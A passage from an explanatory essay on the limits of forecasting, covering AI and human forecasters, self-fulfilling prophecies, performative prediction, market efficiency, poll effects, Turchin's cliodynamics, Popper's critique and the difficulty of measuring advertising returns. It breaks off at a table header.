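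A model trained on recent text has already learned what happened in 2020 and can't reliably set that knowledge aside. This makes it hard to test long-range forecasting by giving the model only information from, say, 2010 and asking it about 2020. *AI Forecasting in 2026* (2026) cites a study in which the Brier scores of models told to pretend ignorance differed by 52% from those of models that really were ignorant. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* describes an ideal experiment in which all knowledge of modern events is first removed from a model.

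AI may let people forecast somewhat further ahead, because a system that reads more can reduce both learning error and the error that comes from missing information. De Neufville describes one that read Amharic election results in official Ethiopian documents for a single question, and says an AI can do in half an hour research that would take him a week. The Hindustan Times reports that a forecast from superforecasters costs more than $10,000 and takes a week, while one company's AI produces a forecast in ten minutes for a few dollars. At that price and speed, people could update forecasts on thousands of questions daily.

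So far, though, the scores show AI forecasters drawing level with good human forecasters. If AI forecasters pass superforecasters and keep improving, then even the best humans were well short of the limit of predictability. If they stall at about the same level despite using far more information, it is more likely that both are near that limit for questions of this length. The narrowing of the gap on Metaculus from −20.0 to −0.26 fits either possibility, because it shows only that AI has nearly caught up.

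About a year before *The AI Forecasting Agenda* appeared, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how a particular election result would change the chance of a stock market crash. Anyone who wants to steer events needs to answer such questions. Human and AI forecasters have also repeatedly underestimated progress in AI itself. Earlier in 2026, they gave a 5% chance that an AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous unsolved questions in mathematics, by the end of the year. Astral Codex Ten counts this forecast among the failures. Some experts see these misses as a single correlated error. Others suspect that starting from past frequencies, which works well elsewhere, fails in a field that is changing this fast.

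### Rare, extreme events

Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a former options trader, argued in *The Black Swan* (2007) that a few rare and extreme events, such as world wars and financial crashes, shape history more than all the ordinary ones. Too few of them have occurred to show how often they happen, and scoring well on a hundred everyday questions does not show that a forecaster can foresee them.

Forecasts of rare events are hard to test against the historical record. Suppose one forecaster gives a great-power war a 1% chance each year and another gives it 2%. The chance of 50 years without such a war is 61% on the first estimate and 36% on the second, so 50 years without one would favour the first forecaster by less than two to one. That is too little evidence to tell which forecaster to believe, and a more intelligent observer with the same record would be in much the same position.

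Yes-or-no questions also leave out the size of an event, as Taleb and Tetlock pointed out in a 2013 paper on the difference between binary prediction and true exposure. A forecaster may correctly predict that a war will break out without knowing whether it will kill two thousand people or two million.

Tetlock replies that a rough probability is better than none, and that large events often have smaller precursors, such as troop movements or a broken treaty, which forecasters can predict and be scored on. Many decisions also don't need a precise probability. Suppose a pandemic would cost a country $1 trillion, and stockpiles costing $1 billion a year would halve the loss. The stockpiles are worth buying if the yearly chance of a pandemic is above 0.2%. Two forecasters who put it at 1% and 2% would both buy them. If they put it at 0.1% and 0.3%, they would make different decisions, and the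 historical record is too short to show who is right.

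## What happens when people learn of the prediction?

Forecasting tournaments score forecasters as if their forecasts had no effect on events. This assumption is usually safe, since few voters or generals read tournament forecasts. But a central bank's growth forecast, or a poll published a week before an election, reaches the people whose behaviour it describes, and they may act on it.

The sociologist Robert Merton named the two basic cases. In a self-fulfilling prophecy, a false belief makes people act in ways that make it true. *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (Merton, 1948) illustrates this with a parable set in 1932, in which a solvent bank becomes insolvent because depositors believe a rumour that it already is and rush to withdraw their money. A self-negating prediction, which Merton called a "suicidal prophecy", makes people act in ways that prevent it from coming true. His example,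 in a 1936 paper, was Karl Marx's forecast that wealth would become concentrated and workers poorer. Socialist campaigning helped workers to organise and bargain together, which slowed this process.

Real cases of self-fulfilling predictions are hard to identify. A bank can fail because depositors panic or because it is insolvent, and the depositors can't tell which is happening. Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, proposes asking whether the outcome would have been different if people had believed something else. Economic historians try to predict past bank failures from each bank's earlier accounts and from outside shocks, and a self-fulfilling panic remains plausible only where they can't. Experimenters can instead create the belief themselves. In a well-known study, researchers convinced teachers that certain pupils, chosen at random, had unusual potential, then compared those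 pupils with their classmates at the end of the year. Biggs thinks such experiments underestimate the effect of beliefs, because participants often suspect a trick.

### Can a published forecast come true?

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that economic forecasting was impossible with the tools of economic theory and statistics alone. He thought that any forecast with enough authority and reach would defeat itself by causing economic activity that changed the outcome (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023, *Performative Prediction*).

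The reply came in 1954, from Grunberg and Modigliani, in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and from Herbert Simon, who studied election forecasts. They accepted that a published forecast changes the outcome, but argued that a forecaster can allow for the change. Suppose 60% of voters would support a candidate if nobody published a forecast, and that some supporters stay at home when victory looks safe. If f is the published forecast of the candidate's share,

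actual share = 0.60 − 0.4 × (f − 0.5)

Publishing the private forecast of 0.60 reduces the candidate's share to 0.56, which makes the forecast wrong. To be accurate, a published forecast f must equal the share that results from publishing it. Solving f = 0.60 − 0.4(f − 0.5) gives f = 0.8/1.4, or about 0.571. That forecast comes true when published, although the candidate would have got 0.60 without a published forecast.

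Such a value, called a fixed point, exists whenever the result responds continuously to the forecast, meaning without sudden jumps. If the forecast is 0, the result can't be lower than the forecast, and if the forecast is 1, the result can't be higher. As the forecast rises smoothly from 0 to 1, the result goes from being at or above it to being at or below it, so somewhere the two must be equal. (Vote shares come in whole votes, so in practice the match may be off by a vote or two.)

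The theorem does not give a way to find the fixed point. One obvious method is to publish a forecast, poll people again, and publish the new result instead. The table compares the voters above with voters who react more strongly to forecasts, for whom the 0.4 in the formula becomes 1.2.

| Round | Forecast, mild response | Result | Forecast, strong response | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.560 | 0.600 | 0.480 |
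| 2 | 0.560 | 0.576 | 0.480 | 0.624 |
| 3 | 0.576 | 0.570 | 0.624 | 0.451 |
| 4 | 0.570 | 0.572 | 0.451 | 0.659 |

With the mild response, each round shrinks the distance to the fixed point to 40% of its previous value. With the strong response, the distance grows by a fifth each round, even though a correct forecast exists at about 0.545. To publish that forecast straight away, a forecaster would need to know the response formula in advance.

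Palacio-Vera's main objection to the 1954 result, in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (2023), is that the forecaster must know how people will respond, including how many will believe the forecast. Every degree of belief has its own fixed point. But he shows that if many people do the opposite of what they expect others to do, as drivers do when they avoid busy roads, and if they learn from their mistakes, a correct public forecast is possible without knowing how far people will believe it. In *On the predictability of economic events*, Jordan (1980) used a general model of an economy under uncertainty and found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist, even when the economy is well-behaved, unless the forecaster uses a very narrow class of data.

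When people copy one another, there may be several correct forecasts. In Merton's parable, a trusted forecaster will be right whether they announce that the bank will fail or that it will survive. Accuracy therefore gives no reason to prefer either forecast, and the forecaster in effect chooses what happens to the bank. Palacio-Vera notes that in such groups, a public prediction can be correct if everyone believes the forecaster, even when no correct private prediction is possible.

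### Telling one person what they will do

The 1954 argument fails if behaviour changes abruptly as the forecast changes. For example, a contrarian might hear a yes-or-no forecast of whether he will have coffee and always do the opposite. Either forecast will be wrong once he hears it, however much the forecaster knows about him. Morgenstern's illustration was similar. If Sherlock Holmes expects his enemy Moriarty to wait at Dover, he leaves the train at Canterbury, but Moriarty can work this out, and Holmes can anticipate that too.

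Forecasting a probability doesn't help much with a contrarian who does the opposite of whatever he hears predicted. If he tosses a coin whenever he hears "50%", that forecast is correct but useless. A forecaster can be right every time by sealing the prediction in an envelope so that the contrarian doesn't see it. The problem doesn't depend on free will, since an engineer could easily build a lamp that reads a forecast of whether it will be on and does the opposite.

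A public forecast is easier to get right for a crowd of contrarians than for a single one. Suppose each of 10,000 drivers avoids the motorway when the predicted traffic is above a level that differs from driver to driver. Each driver switches abruptly, but the total on the motorway falls gradually as the forecast rises, so some forecast of the total will come true if published.

Donald MacKay, a British physicist who studied the brain, applied similar reasoning to ordinary people who have no wish to be difficult. His argument, which he developed from the late 1950s, goes roughly as follows:

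1. Suppose that everything a woman believes has some counterpart in the state of her brain.
2. A scientist with a complete record of her brain calculates that she will choose tea.
3. The calculation describes a brain that hasn't yet heard the prediction. If she hears and believes it, her brain changes, and the calculation is out of date.
4. The scientist can redo the calculation to allow for her believing it. But the new prediction describes the brain she will have if she believes it, so she would not be making a mistake if she rejected it.

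MacKay concluded that there is no complete prediction of a person's decision that she would be wrong to reject before making up her mind, even if her brain is deterministic. By contrast, an astronomer's prediction of an eclipse is correct whether or not anyone believes it.

MacKay's argument is weakest in its step from brain states to choices. Hearing "you will choose tea" changes something in her brain, but if she has drunk tea every morning for 30 years, it probably won't change what she orders. The prediction of her choice is then correct whether or not she believes it. The scientist can also tell someone else the prediction without conflicting with the argument. MacKay's conclusion therefore limits what others can tell a person about choices that might change if she is told about them, but not how accurately a silent observer can predict those choices.

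Izolda Takács traces a paradox of this kind to papers the philosopher Karl Popper published in 1950. She draws a much stronger conclusion from it, arguing that an omniscient predictor can't exist and that determinism contradicts itself. This seems too strong. Determinism is the claim that earlier states of the world fix later ones, which doesn't imply that anyone inside the world can announce a correct prediction to a person determined to prove it wrong.

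### Models that change the people they predict

When a statistical model is used to make predictions about many people, its predictions can change the data that its next version learns from. In 2020 Perdomo and colleagues described this effect mathematically and called it performative prediction. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give the example of a video site that prominently displays the videos its model predicts a visitor will like, which makes the visitor more likely to watch them.

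A simple case shows how it works. Suppose a lender makes one forecast of the default rate for a whole group of borrowers, and charges them more when the forecast is higher. Higher payments push more of them into default:

default rate = 0.20 + 0.5 × forecast

If the lender starts with a forecast of 0, 20% of borrowers default. It updates the forecast to 20% and charges more, and 30% default. The next default rates are 35% and 37.5%, and the process settles at 40%, where the forecast matches the outcome. Perdomo and colleagues call such a prediction performatively stable, meaning it is the best available for the data that its own use produces. The lender's records would not show that the forecast had helped to double the default rate.

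A performatively optimal prediction has the smallest error once people have responded to it, and it can differ from a stable prediction. At the stable forecast of 40%, the average squared error is 0.24, because the forecast matches the group's default rate but doesn't identify which borrowers will default. If the lender forecasts 0 instead, only 20% default. That forecast is wrong, but its average squared error is 0.20, the lowest possible in this example, because a group in which 20% default is easier to predict than one in which 40% do.

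Hardt and Mendler-Dünner split the error of a new model into two parts to show where such gains come from:

error after deployment = error on today's data + change in error because the data shift

Reducing the first part is ordinary learning, while reducing the second is steering, which means moving people towards behaviour that is easier to predict. When the lender switches from 40% to 0, its error on today's borrowers rises from 0.24 to 0.40, but the shift in their behaviour then lowers it by 0.20. Steering happens to help the borrowers here, but on a video site it could mean pushing viewers towards whatever makes their next click easiest to predict. How far a company could do this depends on its power over its users, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call performative power and connect with competition law.

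Repeated retraining converges on a stable model only under certain conditions. Perdomo and colleagues proved that it does if the data respond weakly enough to changes in the model, and if the measure of error is smooth and has a sharp enough minimum. After k rounds,

distance to the stable model ≤ (εβ/γ)ᵏ × starting distance

where ε measures how strongly the data respond to the model, β how quickly the gradient of the error changes with the data, and γ how sharply the error curves around its minimum. The ratio εβ/γ must be below 1. In the lending example it is 0.5, so each round halves the distance. In the election it is 0.4 for the mild response and 1.2 for the strong one, which is why the second sequence in the table runs away.

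Human forecasters can also gain by steering the outcome. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, studied scoring rules, such as the Brier score, that reward honesty when forecasts have no influence. Suppose an event has a 70% chance, and publishing a forecast moves the true chance halfway towards the forecast. An honest forecaster says 70%, the chance stays at 70%, and the expected Brier score is 0.21. A forecaster who claims certainty raises the chance to 85% and expects a score of 0.15, which is better because lower Brier scores are better. Chan also considered fining forecasters whom an audit catches misreporting. Adding fines to these scoring rules brought forecasts closer to the true probability, but the forecaster's best choice still generally differed from it. Paying forecasters a fixed fee and relying only on the fines did make honesty the best policy,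 but that assumes an auditor can tell what the true probability was.

These are models of incentives, and they don't show how far any real lender, platform or forecaster has moved people in this way.

### Markets and economic policy

In financial markets, a real pattern can disappear when enough people predict it and trade on it. Suppose a share that trades at £100 on Thursdays reliably rises to £102 on Fridays. Traders who notice will buy on Thursday, which pushes up Thursday's price until the remaining gain no longer covers their trading costs.

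Noguer i Alonso (2026), in *Markets Are Not Random, They Are Hard to Predict*, argues that this makes prices hard to predict rather than unpredictable. He relies on a 1980 argument by the economists Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz that if nobody could predict prices at all, nobody would pay to gather information, and then prices could not reflect it. Some predictability must therefore remain, roughly enough to cover the cost of finding it. Competition removes mainly the patterns that traders can exploit cheaply and on a large scale. The size of price swings remains easier to forecast than their direction.

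The difficulty of predicting prices depends on what everyone else knows, so a much better predictor could profit from patterns that others had missed. Its trades would still affect prices, though. A small, discreet investor might exploit a pattern for years, while a fund investing billions would move the price against itself within days, even if its forecasts were just as good.

Government policy can also undermine the pattern it relies on. Chan summarises a 1976 argument by the economist Robert Lucas, now known as the Lucas critique. People change their behaviour in response to a policy, so a model fitted to their past behaviour is likely to give wrong predictions of the policy's effects. In the standard example, unemployment had tended to be low when inflation was high, so a government might try to lower unemployment by raising inflation. But once workers and firms expect the inflation,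 they build it into wages and prices, and the benefit fades.

Economists responded by modelling expectations directly. In the theory of rational expectations, which John Muth proposed in 1961, people expect what the model predicts. This is again a fixed point, since the forecast has to be correct after everyone has acted on it. This is a strong assumption, because real people have neither the model nor the time to work through it. The critique applies to models that only summarise past behaviour, so a predictor that understood why people behave as they do could in principle anticipate their response to a new policy.

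### Do polls and betting odds move voters?

The election example assumed a large response, in which every extra point in the forecast lowered the candidate's result by 0.4 points. Real polls may not even shift votes in a consistent direction. Voters may join the side that is ahead (a bandwagon effect) or rally to the side that is behind (an underdog effect). According to *Bandwagon Effects in British Elections, 1885-1910*, it remains disputed which effect is normal, and the answer may depend on the country and on whether people are responding to polls or to early results in an election held over several days.

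Lammers, Bukowski and colleagues, in *Disentangling the Factors Behind Shifting Voting Intentions*, attribute the bandwagon effect to quick mental shortcuts and the underdog effect to a concern for fairness. If both effects operate in the same electorate, they will partly cancel out, and a small overall shift could hide larger movements in each direction. In an experiment published in 1971, people switched sides only when poll figures came with material designed to arouse their emotions.

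Prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price serves as a probability, have given voters another public forecast. In *Price as Focal Point*, Nechepurenko (2026) concludes from earlier research that such forecasts have mixed effects on voters and that people often overstate these effects. He thinks donors, party leaders and journalists respond more strongly, because they have to guess which candidates others will support. His main example is the June 2024 debate between Joe Biden and Donald Trump. On the betting site Polymarket, the reported odds that Biden would withdraw rose from about 19% before the debate to about 50% the next day, and donors and party figures could see those odds while deciding whether to stand by him.

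The example doesn't show that the odds influenced anyone. Donors had watched the same debate, and the market price may have reflected what they already thought. Nechepurenko notes that a price movement doesn't establish an effect on the outcome. The price of a bet on a Trump victory jumped by 11 cents on the dollar after the debate, but four hours later it was only two cents above its starting point. After the attempt to assassinate Trump in July, a jump of the same size lasted for at least four hours. Nechepurenko predicts that lasting movements influence people more, which is plausible but needs testing against donations or endorsements.

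If publishing a forecast has little effect on voters, the problem for forecasters is small too. With a response of 0.02 instead of 0.4, publishing a forecast of 60% would produce a share of 59.8%, a difference too small for pollsters to notice. Forecasts of bank runs and currency crises are more dangerous, because each person gains by acting before the others. Song markets fall in between. When Salganik and Watts inverted their music charts, the false rankings came only partly true.

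### Predictors that stay silent

A forecaster who keeps a prediction secret avoids the problems raised by the contrarian, MacKay's argument and the runaway polls. Grunberg and Modigliani concluded that the main difficulty in predicting social events is getting the private prediction right, and that publishing it adds comparatively little difficulty. W. L. Crum, who worked for Harvard's economic forecasting service, later told students that in the summer of 1929 an assistant's charts pointed to a sharp downturn. Crum saw no reason for one in current business conditions and feared that the service's influence might itself harm the markets, so he left the warning out of the published report.

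A secret forecast can still change the outcome if the forecaster acts on it. The borrowers in the lending example never see their predicted default rate, but they pay interest based on it. In Merton's example, two governments each believe that war between them is inevitable. Even if neither announces this belief, each can see the other buying weapons, and the stockpiles help to bring about the war.

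A predictor that intends to act therefore has to forecast how people will respond to its own actions, and past data may not contain the answer. The lender's records show how borrowers behave at a 40% rate. To learn how they would behave at a lower rate, the lender has to try one or understand borrowers well enough to work it out.

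## Can history be made a predictive science?

Most of the forecasts described so far look a few months or years ahead. Peter Turchin, a population ecologist who turned to history, thinks researchers can forecast some features of societies over decades. He calls his field cliodynamics, after Clio, the Greek muse of history. Its practitioners write theories of social change as equations and test them against data from past societies. In a 2010 letter to *Nature*, Turchin claimed that large societies go through recurring and predictable waves of political instability. People often compare cliodynamics to psychohistory, the fictional science in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* novels, which predicts the fate of a galactic empire but not of any individual.

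Turchin says he predicts risk factors and phases of strain rather than precise events, according to Guardians of Democracy's *The Scholar Who Predicted America's Breakdown Says It's Just Beginning* (2025). He also told VICE that nobody can predict the future "in any absolute sense".

### From falling wages to political crisis

Turchin's forecasts rest on structural-demographic theory, which Jack Goldstone, later one of the makers of the task force's model of instability, proposed in a 1991 book on early modern revolutions. Goldstone compared revolutions to earthquakes, in which pressure builds slowly until a sudden event, the trigger, releases it. Turchin (2013), in *Modeling Social Pressures Toward Political Instability*, gives the example of the Tunisian fruit vendor who set himself on fire and so triggered the Arab Spring. He thinks such triggers may be impossible to predict, but that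 researchers can measure the pressure. In his account, it builds as follows:

1. The supply of workers grows faster than the demand for them, so wages fall behind economic output. Many of the workers are young, and many move to cities, where protest is easier to organise.
2. Employers and owners keep the difference. More people become rich, and more people seek elite careers.
3. The number of elite positions, such as government offices, doesn't keep up. Turchin calls this surplus of candidates "elite overproduction". Some of those who miss out turn against the system and become its radical opponents.
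4. The state runs up debts, and people stop trusting it.
5. Some accident then sets off riots, a revolution or a civil war.

### The Political Stress Indicator

Turchin, adapting an idea of Goldstone's, combines these pressures in one number:

Political Stress Indicator = mass mobilisation potential × elite mobilisation potential × state fiscal distress

Each component is itself a product:

- mass mobilisation potential = (1 / relative wage) × share of people in cities × share of people in their twenties
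- elite mobilisation potential = (1 / relative elite income) × (number of elites / number of government posts)
- state fiscal distress = (national debt / GDP) × share of people who distrust the government

The relative wage is a worker's wage divided by GDP per head, and relative elite income is average elite income divided by GDP per head. The table shows an invented country in which every ingredient gets moderately worse.

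| Component | Changes | Component multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Mass mobilisation potential | relative wage falls 20%; city share rises from 75% to 80%; share in their twenties rises from 14% to 15.4% | 1.25 × 1.07 × 1.10 = 1.47 |
| Elite mobilisation potential | relative elite income falls 10%; elites per government post rise 20% | 1.11 × 1.20 = 1.33 |
| State fiscal distress | debt rises from 60% to 75% of GDP; distrust rises from 60% to 72% | 1.25 × 1.20 = 1.50 |
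| Political Stress Indicator | all of the above | 1.47 × 1.33 × 1.50 = 2.93 |

No ingredient changed by more than a quarter, but the indicator almost tripled. An average of the three components would have risen by only 43%. Turchin acknowledges that multiplying the components is an assumption. It makes some sense, since angry workers without leaders, or ambitious leaders without followers, are less dangerous than both together. But multiplying also compounds errors, so if a researcher overstated the growth of each of the seven ingredients by 10%, the indicator would be nearly twice as high as it should be.

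The three components are also less independent than they look. For the American forecast, Turchin didn't count the elites. He calculated their numbers from wages:

yearly change in elites per head = μ × (w₀ − w) / w

Here w is the relative wage, w₀ is the wage level at which there is no net upward or downward mobility, and μ sets the speed of mobility. He then calculated elite incomes from wages and the number of elites. Falling wages therefore push up two of the three components, and an error in the wage series would affect both.

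Turchin has other evidence on elites in *Age of Discord II*, which reports that the largest American fortunes and the cost of an elite education, both relative to median income, shared a common trend with polarisation in Congress from 1780 to 2010. This trend is almost a mirror image of a separate index of ordinary people's well-being. Polarisation is an awkward choice, though, because it is close to the conflict the theory is supposed to explain.

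### The 2010 forecast

In early 2010 *Nature* asked scientists to forecast the next decade. Turchin replied that the decade was "likely to be a period of growing instability" in the United States and western Europe. He says in *The Science behind My Forecast for 2020* that he already had a working model, but published the details later because the letter had to be very short.

Turchin and Korotayev (2020), in *The 2010 structural-demographic forecast for the 2010–2020 decade*, checked the forecast against a commercial archive of political events. They counted anti-government demonstrations (peaceful gatherings of at least 100 people) and riots (violent clashes of more than 100 people) from 1946 to 2018. In the United States, both peaked in the late 1960s and stayed low until 2010, after which the yearly numbers rose about tenfold. Britain's pattern was similar, except that its earlier peak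 came in the early 1980s. The numbers also rose sharply in France, Italy and Spain after 2010.

Riots dominated the peak of American unrest in the 1960s, but after 2010 peaceful demonstrations were five times as common as riots. Turchin and Korotayev still judged the forecast accurate. They finished their analysis in January 2020, before the pandemic and the protests over the police killing of George Floyd.

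### What can one success show?

Turchin deserves some credit for forecasting a reversal. By 2010 violent unrest had been declining for 25 to 40 years, depending on the country, and anyone who extended the trend would have been wrong. The psychologist Steven Pinker published a well-known book on the decline of violence the following year. However, Turchin's forecast was easier to get right because riots were already close to zero, so almost any change would have been an increase.

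The letter used the word "likely" and gave no probability, so nobody can calculate a Brier score for it. A successful prediction also supports a theory only to the extent that it differed from other people's predictions. Suppose the theory implied an 80% chance of rising unrest and a sceptic expected 40%. A rise would then double the odds that the theory is right, which would raise a 20% chance of its being right to 33%. The economist Robin Hanson reached a similar view before the event, writing on his blog, Overcoming Bias, that the evidence should "mildly raise" his expectation of American instability around 2020.

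The forecast's target was also broad, and accounts of it differ. Turchin and Korotayev say it covered the whole decade from 2010 to 2020. Dahl (2013), in *Commentary on his paper in Nature*, read it as a warning of a peak in 2020, and Turchin later described it as a forecast for the 2020s. Some of the confusion comes from a second pattern, a cycle of about 50 years with American peaks around 1870, 1920 and 1970. Turchin and Korotayev left this cycle out of their model for simplicity, but noted that it also implied a peak around 2020. Three peaks are weak evidence for a cycle, especially since the one due in 1820 did not occur. Turchin and Korotayev suggest that good structural conditions suppressed it.

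Turchin and Korotayev also chose the measures of unrest themselves, ten years later, when the broad course of events was known. They left out purges, revolutions and major government crises because these are too rare in rich democracies to show a trend. But a sceptic could fairly ask whether another reasonable measure would have shown a fall.

If five countries with different wages, elites and debts all saw unrest rise at about the same time, a shared cause such as the financial crisis or social media could explain it at least as well as pressures inside each country. Turchin and Korotayev acknowledge that the indicator leaves out outside influences. They also had full models only for the United States and Britain, and the British one, by Ortmans et al. (2017) in *Modelling Social Pressures*, appeared after most of the decade had passed.

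### A forecast with numbers in it

Turchin later made a much more testable forecast. In January 2017, in *A Quantitative Prediction for Political Violence in the 2020s*, he set two thresholds for the United States: more than 100 deadly political events in five years, and more than five deaths per million people over the same period. He wrote that the theory would be wrong if violence had not passed these thresholds by 2025.

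In *Revisiting a 2017 Prediction* (2026), Turchin announced that the forecast had come true, because the latest five-year period had just passed 100 events. The post gives no figure for deaths. Five deaths per million would mean about 1,700 people in a country of 340 million, or 17 for each of 100 events. That many deaths seems unlikely, because he reports that individuals, not groups, now commit most of the attacks. He warned in 2017 that a single bombing can make the death rate jump, which is a good reason to trust that measure less, but he included it in the test.

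A simpler method might also have passed the first threshold. Mike Alexander, a reader who commented on the 2017 post, compared the database with a magazine's list of mass shootings. He estimated about 12 deadly rampages per five years in the 1980s and 30 between 1991 and 2010, and projected about 70 for the years after that. Extending this trend could have given a forecast of about 100 by the early 2020s without a theory of elites. In the terms used for other forecasts, Turchin's was accurate, but nobody has shown that it had skill.

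In his 2017 post, he also expected the violence to be worse than it was around 1970. In 2026, the political scientist Nathan Kalmoe wrote in Liberal Currents' *The Return of Political Violence* that political violence was much lower than in America's worst eras, though he thought the trends resembled the beginnings of those eras.

Turchin's team is now adapting the model to twelve more countries and plans to publish a forecast for each. These forecasts will be a stronger test if the team states its measures and probabilities beforehand and compares the results with a simple extrapolation. But *Work on Political Instability*, a list on Turchin's website, also includes an interview in the French magazine L'Express whose headline attributes to him an undated prediction that Europe will disintegrate.

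Even a perfect indicator would leave the outcome of a crisis open. In *How Do Societies End "End Times"?*, Turchin (2025) compares a society approaching a crisis to a massive ball rolling down a narrow valley. At the crisis point the valley opens out, and some paths lead to collapse while others avoid a revolution or civil war. The theory is therefore of little use for predicting which outcome will follow, which is what most people would want to know.

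### Seshat and the moralising gods

Testing theories of this kind takes data on many societies. In 2011 Turchin and colleagues founded Seshat, a databank in which researchers record facts about past societies, such as population, levels of government and types of weapon, in a standard form. Turchin, Currie and colleagues (2017), in *Quantitative historical analysis uncovers a single dimension of complexity*, used it to study 414 societies from 30 regions over 10,000 years. They found that size, government, writing and other features tend to grow together, so a single scale of complexity accounts for about three-quarters of the variation in them.

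The databank's most famous result concerned gods who punish people for wronging one another. Some psychologists had argued that belief in such gods came first and made large societies possible, because strangers who feared the same god could trust each other. In 2019 Harvey Whitehouse, Turchin and colleagues reported the reverse in Nature. In their data, moralising gods tended to appear only after societies had passed about a million people.

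Bret Beheim and colleagues then found that the databank had no information for 61% of the entries on moralising gods, mostly for societies of under a million people. The Nature paper had counted all of these as societies without moralising gods. A society without writing leaves no texts about its gods, and writing usually arrives as societies grow. Counting every blank as "no" will therefore make moralising gods seem to arrive late, even if people had believed in them for centuries. When Beheim and colleagues used only the known entries, or filled the gaps with standard statistical methods, the result reversed and the gods came first.

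The authors retracted the paper in 2021. They maintained that their conclusion was right, and in 2022 they published a new analysis of an expanded data set, in which they again found that complexity came first. Outsiders could find the problem only because the team had published its records, which is an argument for open data. The episode also shows how much a finding about world history can depend on one decision about how to treat blank cells.

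### The historians' objections

Historical databanks have gaps, and historians often disagree about the values that are recorded. Turchin and Korotayev cite the crisis of the late Roman Republic, among others, as support for structural-demographic theory, whose explanation of crises relies on a surplus of workers. A census in 28 BC recorded about four million Roman citizens, but historians dispute whether that included women and children. If it did, Italy had perhaps six million people and its free population had been stagnating. If it counted only men, Italy had perhaps 14 million people and the population had grown a great deal. The answer affects how well Rome fits the theory. A databank can record both estimates, but a model has to use one number or a range.

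Selection is another problem, because nearly all the cases on Turchin and Korotayev's list are societies that had a crisis. If researchers find high pressure before 20 revolutions, they still need to know how often high pressure was not followed by one. Hoyer et al. (2025) have begun to address this by studying societies that reformed and recovered after pressure built up and unrest began. These cases help explain how crises end, but in each one a warning based on pressure alone would have overstated the danger.

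Turchin and Korotayev accept that the first tests were partly circular, because Goldstone had built the theory from some of the same cases. They argue that most later tests used new cases, and that "predicting" past events the theory's makers didn't know about is normal practice in geology and evolutionary biology. That is a fair defence, as long as the researcher who codes the evidence doesn't know which answer would suit the theory.

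Other critics reject the project itself. Tales of Times Forgotten's *No, History Doesn't Need to be "Mathematized"* (2020) disputes Turchin's argument that history must become mathematical because other sciences have, and also objects that societies don't follow precise universal laws. The first objection is sound, but the second matters less because a useful forecast needs only a tendency that holds more often than chance.

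### Popper's argument

Karl Popper offered a more general objection in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). His argument runs:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict by scientific methods what science will discover, because anyone who could state a future discovery in full would already have made it.
3. So nobody can predict the future course of history.

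A forecaster in 1900 could not have allowed for nuclear weapons without knowing some nuclear physics. Popper accepted that social scientists can make conditional predictions, such as what will happen to prices if a government does a certain thing, but he argued against forecasting history as a whole.

Turchin gives a partial answer in Walker's interview *Peter Turchin — Why Societies Fall Apart*, where he says that the evolution of technology is "to a certain degree predictable". For example, engineers forecast for decades that computer chips would get steadily denser without knowing which inventions would make it happen. Popper's second step rules out stating a discovery in advance, but not estimating roughly when somebody will make one or how much it will matter. The step also doesn't apply to a predictor that already knows what people are about to find out, because it could take those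 discoveries into account.

Structural-demographic theory is still vulnerable to a version of the argument. Its early tests concerned farming societies, where population pressed against the supply of land. Industrial technology broke that link in a way nobody could have predicted by studying medieval harvests. Slate Star Codex's review of Turchin's book on the United States was fairly favorable to the theory's account of farming societies but found many reasons to doubt that it should work for a modern economy. Turchin and Korotayev reply that the same pressures still operate, but that each modern country needs its own model. A new technology that changed the demand for workers or the number of elite jobs could make those models out of date too.

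## How much do advertising and nudges change behaviour?

Advertising is one of the largest organised attempts to change what people do. Advertisers in the United States spent $256 billion in 2019 (Shapiro, Hitsch and Tuchman, 2021, *TV Advertising Effectiveness and Profitability*). They mostly can't tell whether that money was well spent, because what people buy also depends on payday, the weather, an empty fridge and much else that advertisers don't see, which makes the effect of any one advertisement hard to detect.

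### Why the effects are hard to measure

Suppose a shop's customers spend £10 each on average over two weeks. Most buy nothing and a few spend hundreds, so the standard deviation might be £100, ten times the mean. An advertisement that raises sales by 5% adds 50p per person. A common rule of thumb gives the size of experiment that has an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, at the usual threshold for statistical significance:

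people needed in each group = 16 × (standard deviation / effect)²

Here that is 16 × (100 / 0.50)², or 640,000 people who see the advertisement and another 640,000 who don't.

*The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (Lewis and Rao, 2015) reports on 25 field experiments in which American retailers and brokerages spent $2.8 million on digital advertising. The standard deviation of sales per person was commonly about ten times the mean. The median confidence interval for the return on advertising was more than 100 percentage points wide. With an interval that wide, a campaign with an estimated profit of 20% might have lost 30% or made 70%.

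An earlier version of the study, *On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (2013), describes a typical retail campaign that cost 14 cents per person. People spent $7 on average, with a standard deviation of $75, and the shop kept half of sales as gross profit. The campaign would therefore earn a 25% return if it raised sales by 35 cents per person. An experiment on two million people would usually detect that increase, but one on 200,000 would miss it 74% of the time. Distinguishing a 25% return from breaking even is much harder. A break-even campaign raises sales by 28 cents per person, only 7 cents less, so by the rule of thumb each group would need about 18 million people.

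An advertising campaign can be profitable even if it accounts for almost none of the variation in what people buy. One such campaign has an R-squared of 0.0000054.

Companies that don't run experiments often compare people who saw an advertisement with people who didn't. This is less reliable than an experiment because companies aim advertisements at likely buyers. If an advertisement costs half a cent to show to each person and the product earns $30 per sale, it breaks even by winning one extra sale from every 6,000 people. If the people who saw it were even half a percentage point more likely to buy anyway, that difference would be 30 times as large as the effect needed to break even.

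In *Close Enough?*, Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022) tested whether better statistics could remove this bias. They took 663 advertising experiments on Facebook, where randomised control groups made it possible to measure the true effect, and estimated the effect again without the control groups. They used more than 5,000 facts about each user to compare people who saw the advertisements with similar people who didn't. One method matched users by how likely they were to see the advertisement. A newer one, double machine learning, also predicts what each user would have done without seeing it. The table gives the median lift, the percentage by which the advertisements raised an outcome among people who saw them.

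| Outcome | Experiment | Double machine learning | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|
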